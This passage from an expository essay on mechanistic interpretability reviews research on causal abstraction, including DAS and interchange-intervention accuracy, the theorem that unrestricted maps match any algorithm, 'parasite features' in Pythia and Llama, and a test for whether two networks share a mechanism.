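Their second experiment used a language model that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. DAS again reached 100% IIA, for a variable that records whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the researchers could split the activations that represented this variable into a representation of each word. The activations still contained the identities of the words, although later steps did not use them. In the equality network, the researchers could not split the representation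 of "these two are equal" into representations of the two objects. They conclude that this network had abstracted the relation from the objects themselves. Because IIA was perfect in both cases, it shows which distinctions later steps do not use, but not which ones the chosen activations have lost.

### A map from any network to any algorithm

Rotations are a small class of translations, and variables might be present in forms that no rotation can separate. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens when researchers allow any invertible map within each layer. They prove that a perfect match then always exists between a network and an algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

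- one could list the possible inputs one by one, which is true of texts and digital images;
- every layer gives different inputs different activations;
- in every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it;
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order; and
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, such a map can work as a lookup table. Each input produces different activations, so the map can encode the input's identity in every group of new coordinates. After an interchange intervention, one group identifies the source and another identifies the base. No single input produces this mixture, so the map can convert it into any activations, including ones that lead to the algorithm's answer. The map itself then implements the algorithm, regardless of what the network does.

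The second assumption matters most for abstraction, because it requires that no layer has merged any inputs. The handmade network with binary inputs violates this assumption, since its first hidden layer has the same activations for 0000 and 1100. The first and third bits are equal in 0000 but unequal in 1100, so no map from that layer, however complicated, can recover whether they are equal. This rules out the alternative algorithm that begins by comparing those two bits. When a layer discards a distinction, researchers can therefore exclude some algorithms without restricting the maps. But Nikolaou and colleagues proved that transformer language models normally give different prompts different activations, so researchers can't use exact merging to exclude algorithms there.

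A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues also trained maps, using invertible networks for the complex ones. For the equality task, they used a network with 16 units in each hidden layer that was right more than 99% of the time. Rotation-like maps worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seems to show where the network stores its judgements about the pairs. This pattern disappeared with the complex maps, which had close to perfect IIA in every layer. The most complex map reached more than 80% IIA even in untrained networks with random weights.

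They also tested Pythia language models with between 31 and 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names come in the same order the second time. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. But complex maps matched the algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size, even though these models do not meet the fifth assumption.

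For the largest model, the most complex map worked almost perfectly at every stage of training, even though the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. Rotation-like maps approached a perfect match only in the fully trained model and roughly followed its accuracy during training, which suggests they measured something the model had learned. But even these maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so a simple map may also learn part of the task.

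The complex maps did worse in a few cases. They scored lower on the two smallest models after training than before it, and one medium-sized map did worse on the largest model at around step 1,000. Sutter, Minder and colleagues suggest that the activations of the small trained models had become so similar in direction that the map could hardly use the differences. At step 1,000, the largest model may have been predicting common words while mostly ignoring the context. If these explanations are right, a perfect map is harder to find in practice when the network has nearly discarded the information the map needs, even though such a map exists in principle.

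### Rocks and rotations

The philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, raised this problem earlier. They argued that if performing a computation only requires some mapping from physical states to computational states, then almost any physical system, even a rock, performs almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that the system must also have a separate part for each part of the computational state, and that these parts must affect each other as the computation specifies, including in circumstances that did not occur.

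Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's requirement precise, but the theorem shows that an unrestricted map can still satisfy it. The theorem is narrower than Putnam's result because it applies only to networks that solve the task and have enough room for the algorithm. It is also stronger because the match has to hold under interventions, and a match made by labelling a rock's past states does not.

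Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the conclusion for their minimal definition of implementation. Anyone who knows a translation that passes the test can completely control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such match is an explanation. We want to know what a system will do with new inputs, after further training, and on tasks nobody has fully specified. An arbitrary translation gives us no reason to expect, for example, that a child who has solved the task with shapes and faces will also solve it with arrows.

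An experiment by Sutter, Minder and colleagues supports this reply. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its IIA was low. The map therefore did not capture a general representation of the order of names, since such a representation should work for new names too.

However, the same maps had scored almost perfectly on an ordinary test of generalisation, which used held-out sentences. The maps had not seen these sentences in training, but the names in them could be familiar. The maps failed when the names were new, so a researcher has to decide which changes an explanation must hold under. The dispute between Franklin-Hall and Woodward was ultimately about this choice of circumstances, and causal abstraction doesn't settle it.

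Even a natural match can fail outside the range of inputs on which it was tested. Given larger numbers, the handmade network answers wrongly when both pairs are unequal but one difference is more than 199 times the other. For the input (200, 0, 1, 0), a is 200 and b is 1, so the output is |199| − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, which means no, although the answer should be yes. Matching B₁ with h₁ and h₂ is natural, and the match is exact for all binary inputs, but it doesn't hold for inputs like this one.

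A failure on new inputs can also come from the map alone. Sutter, Minder and colleagues tried to match the equality network with an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer. IIA stayed at about 50%, the level of guessing, even with complex maps. Further experiments suggested that the identity of the first object was present in the activations but that the map was too small to extract it. Researchers therefore cannot infer from a low score that a variable is missing, or from a high score on familiar kinds of input that the network uses it.

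When several maps pass, researchers can still compare how well they generalise. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work from 2025 in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle new versions of a task. If the task is to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, for instance, a new version might give the price in Turkish lira. These results give some support for restricting the maps to linear ones, but they don't prove that networks must store variables linearly. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have learned representations that are clearly not linear.

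### Parasite features

Using only linear maps avoids the theorem but does not prevent every false match. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network. One direction separates inputs by some property, and shifting activations along the other changes the output. The joined direction then behaves like a variable, even though the network never uses that variable.

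Their example starts with a language model that chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. Suppose we add a unit that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine, and connect it to nothing. The new unit cannot change the model's behaviour, so the distinction it makes is irrelevant to the output.

For example, suppose a state is (g, n), where g is the new unit's activation and n is the coordinate along a direction that controls the verb. The model outputs "is" when n is negative and "are" when it is positive. "The man" produces (−2, −1) and "the woman" produces (2, −1), so the model outputs "is" for both. An experimenter rotates the axes by 45 degrees and copies the coordinate along the direction (1, 1) from "the woman" to "the man". The two states differ by (4, 0), so the copy adds 2 to both g and n and moves the state to (0, 1). The model now outputs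 "are". The experimenter would conclude that a feminine subject leads to a plural verb, although the model never behaves this way on its own.

If the gender activations were only −1 and 1, the copied state would be (0, 0), which is on the boundary. A rotation therefore works only if the gap between the two groups is large enough. A linear map can also stretch the axes to make the gap as large as needed, so parasite features are easier to find when linear maps are allowed as well as rotations.

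Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can always join the two directions if the inputs separate clearly along one of them, shifting activations along the other reliably controls the output, and inputs within each group lie close enough together. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. Neither proof requires the network to ever use the two directions together.

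They found such features in real language models. In Pythia with 1 billion parameters, they used DAS to find a direction that made a feminine subject lead to a plural verb, even though every subject in the data was singular. They got strong effects by rotating the activations and then applying a linear map to just two of the coordinates, and weaker effects with rotations alone.

Nobody would seriously propose that algorithm, so the error is easy to spot. The other task tested a more plausible one. When Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, adds 27 and 64, it might record that the units add up to more than 9 and carry a one to the tens. If it does, replacing this variable with its value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. An existing benchmark for interpretability methods includes this variable. Rotations had failed to find it, but the slightly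 freer maps seemed to succeed.

To check the result, Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved activations to many points in the plane that the map had found and recorded how the answer changed. One diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one, but the answer changed by ten when activations moved along the other diagonal. When a model uses a variable, such as whether the subject is singular or plural in ordinary subject-verb agreement, moving activations along the direction that separates the inputs also changes the output.

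They also removed the plane from the model's activations altogether.

| Activations removed from Llama 3.1 | Accuracy on two-digit sums |
|---|---|
| none | 99.1% |
| the plane found for carrying | 98.8% |
| random planes (average of ten) | 99.12% ± 0.13 |

Interventions on the plane could control the model's answer, but the model hardly needed the plane. Sutter, Yao and colleagues treat this result as strong evidence rather than proof, because removing the plane lowered accuracy slightly more than removing a typical random plane did, and because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The model could also still have a carrying variable in a non-linear form.

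These features are a problem for the reply based on generalisation, because the maps worked on held-out inputs. Testing on new subjects or new sums will not expose a map that has joined two directions present for all inputs of that kind. One also has to check whether the part of the network that records a distinction is the part that produces its effect. In the example with the added unit, changing g alone would not change the verb, which would show that the model ignores gender.

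### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

A perfect IIA also doesn't identify a single algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) showed that several algorithms can fit the same network, and that one algorithm can fit several parts of it. Some of these algorithms are compatible. For example, the handmade equality network matches the algorithm with B₁ and B₂, but it also matches one that calculates only B₁ and then gets the answer from B₁ and the last two bits, which is a less detailed description of the same process. Other algorithms that fit the same network describe incompatible ways of reaching the answer.

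Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks work in the same way, which lets them avoid choosing an algorithm. They count two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They therefore group whole networks, not inputs or activations.

The test uses samples because no one can list every network that implements an algorithm. For each of the two networks, it creates a variant by altering parts that do not affect performance on the task. It then checks whether each network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. Two sets of activations count as similar if a linear map can approximately turn each into the other.

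If the two networks work differently, each should be closer to its own variant every time. If they work in the same way, the variant should win only about half of the comparisons. Let s be the number of wins over n rounds of two comparisons. The score is

1 − |s/n − 1|

With ten rounds, 20 wins give a score of 0 and 10 wins give a score of 1.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six transformers by hand to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count its elements. They made 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate. Scores were high for variants of the same algorithm, but averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The test could therefore distinguish networks with nearly the same behaviour, and its scores also reflected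 the similarity among the sorting methods.

Next they compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier researchers had traced the parts of these models that perform the task and found that the GPT-2 models use one method and the Pythia models another. The new scores were consistent with this finding, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one that uses the same method.

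The evidence from language models is weaker than that from the handwritten networks. Models in one family share much of their design and training, which could make their activations similar even if they used different methods. Some pairs from different families had unexpectedly high scores that Sun and Toneva could not explain. The test also requires someone to have first identified the parts that do not matter for the task, so errors in identifying them would affect the test's results.

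Sun and Toneva prove limits on how far similar activations imply similar algorithms. These limits depend on which maps from network to algorithm are allowed. With unrestricted maps, an algorithm has so many implementations that similarity between two of them is little evidence of whether they share a method. Their approach does not require writing down the algorithm, but it still depends on a restriction on the maps that must be justified separately.
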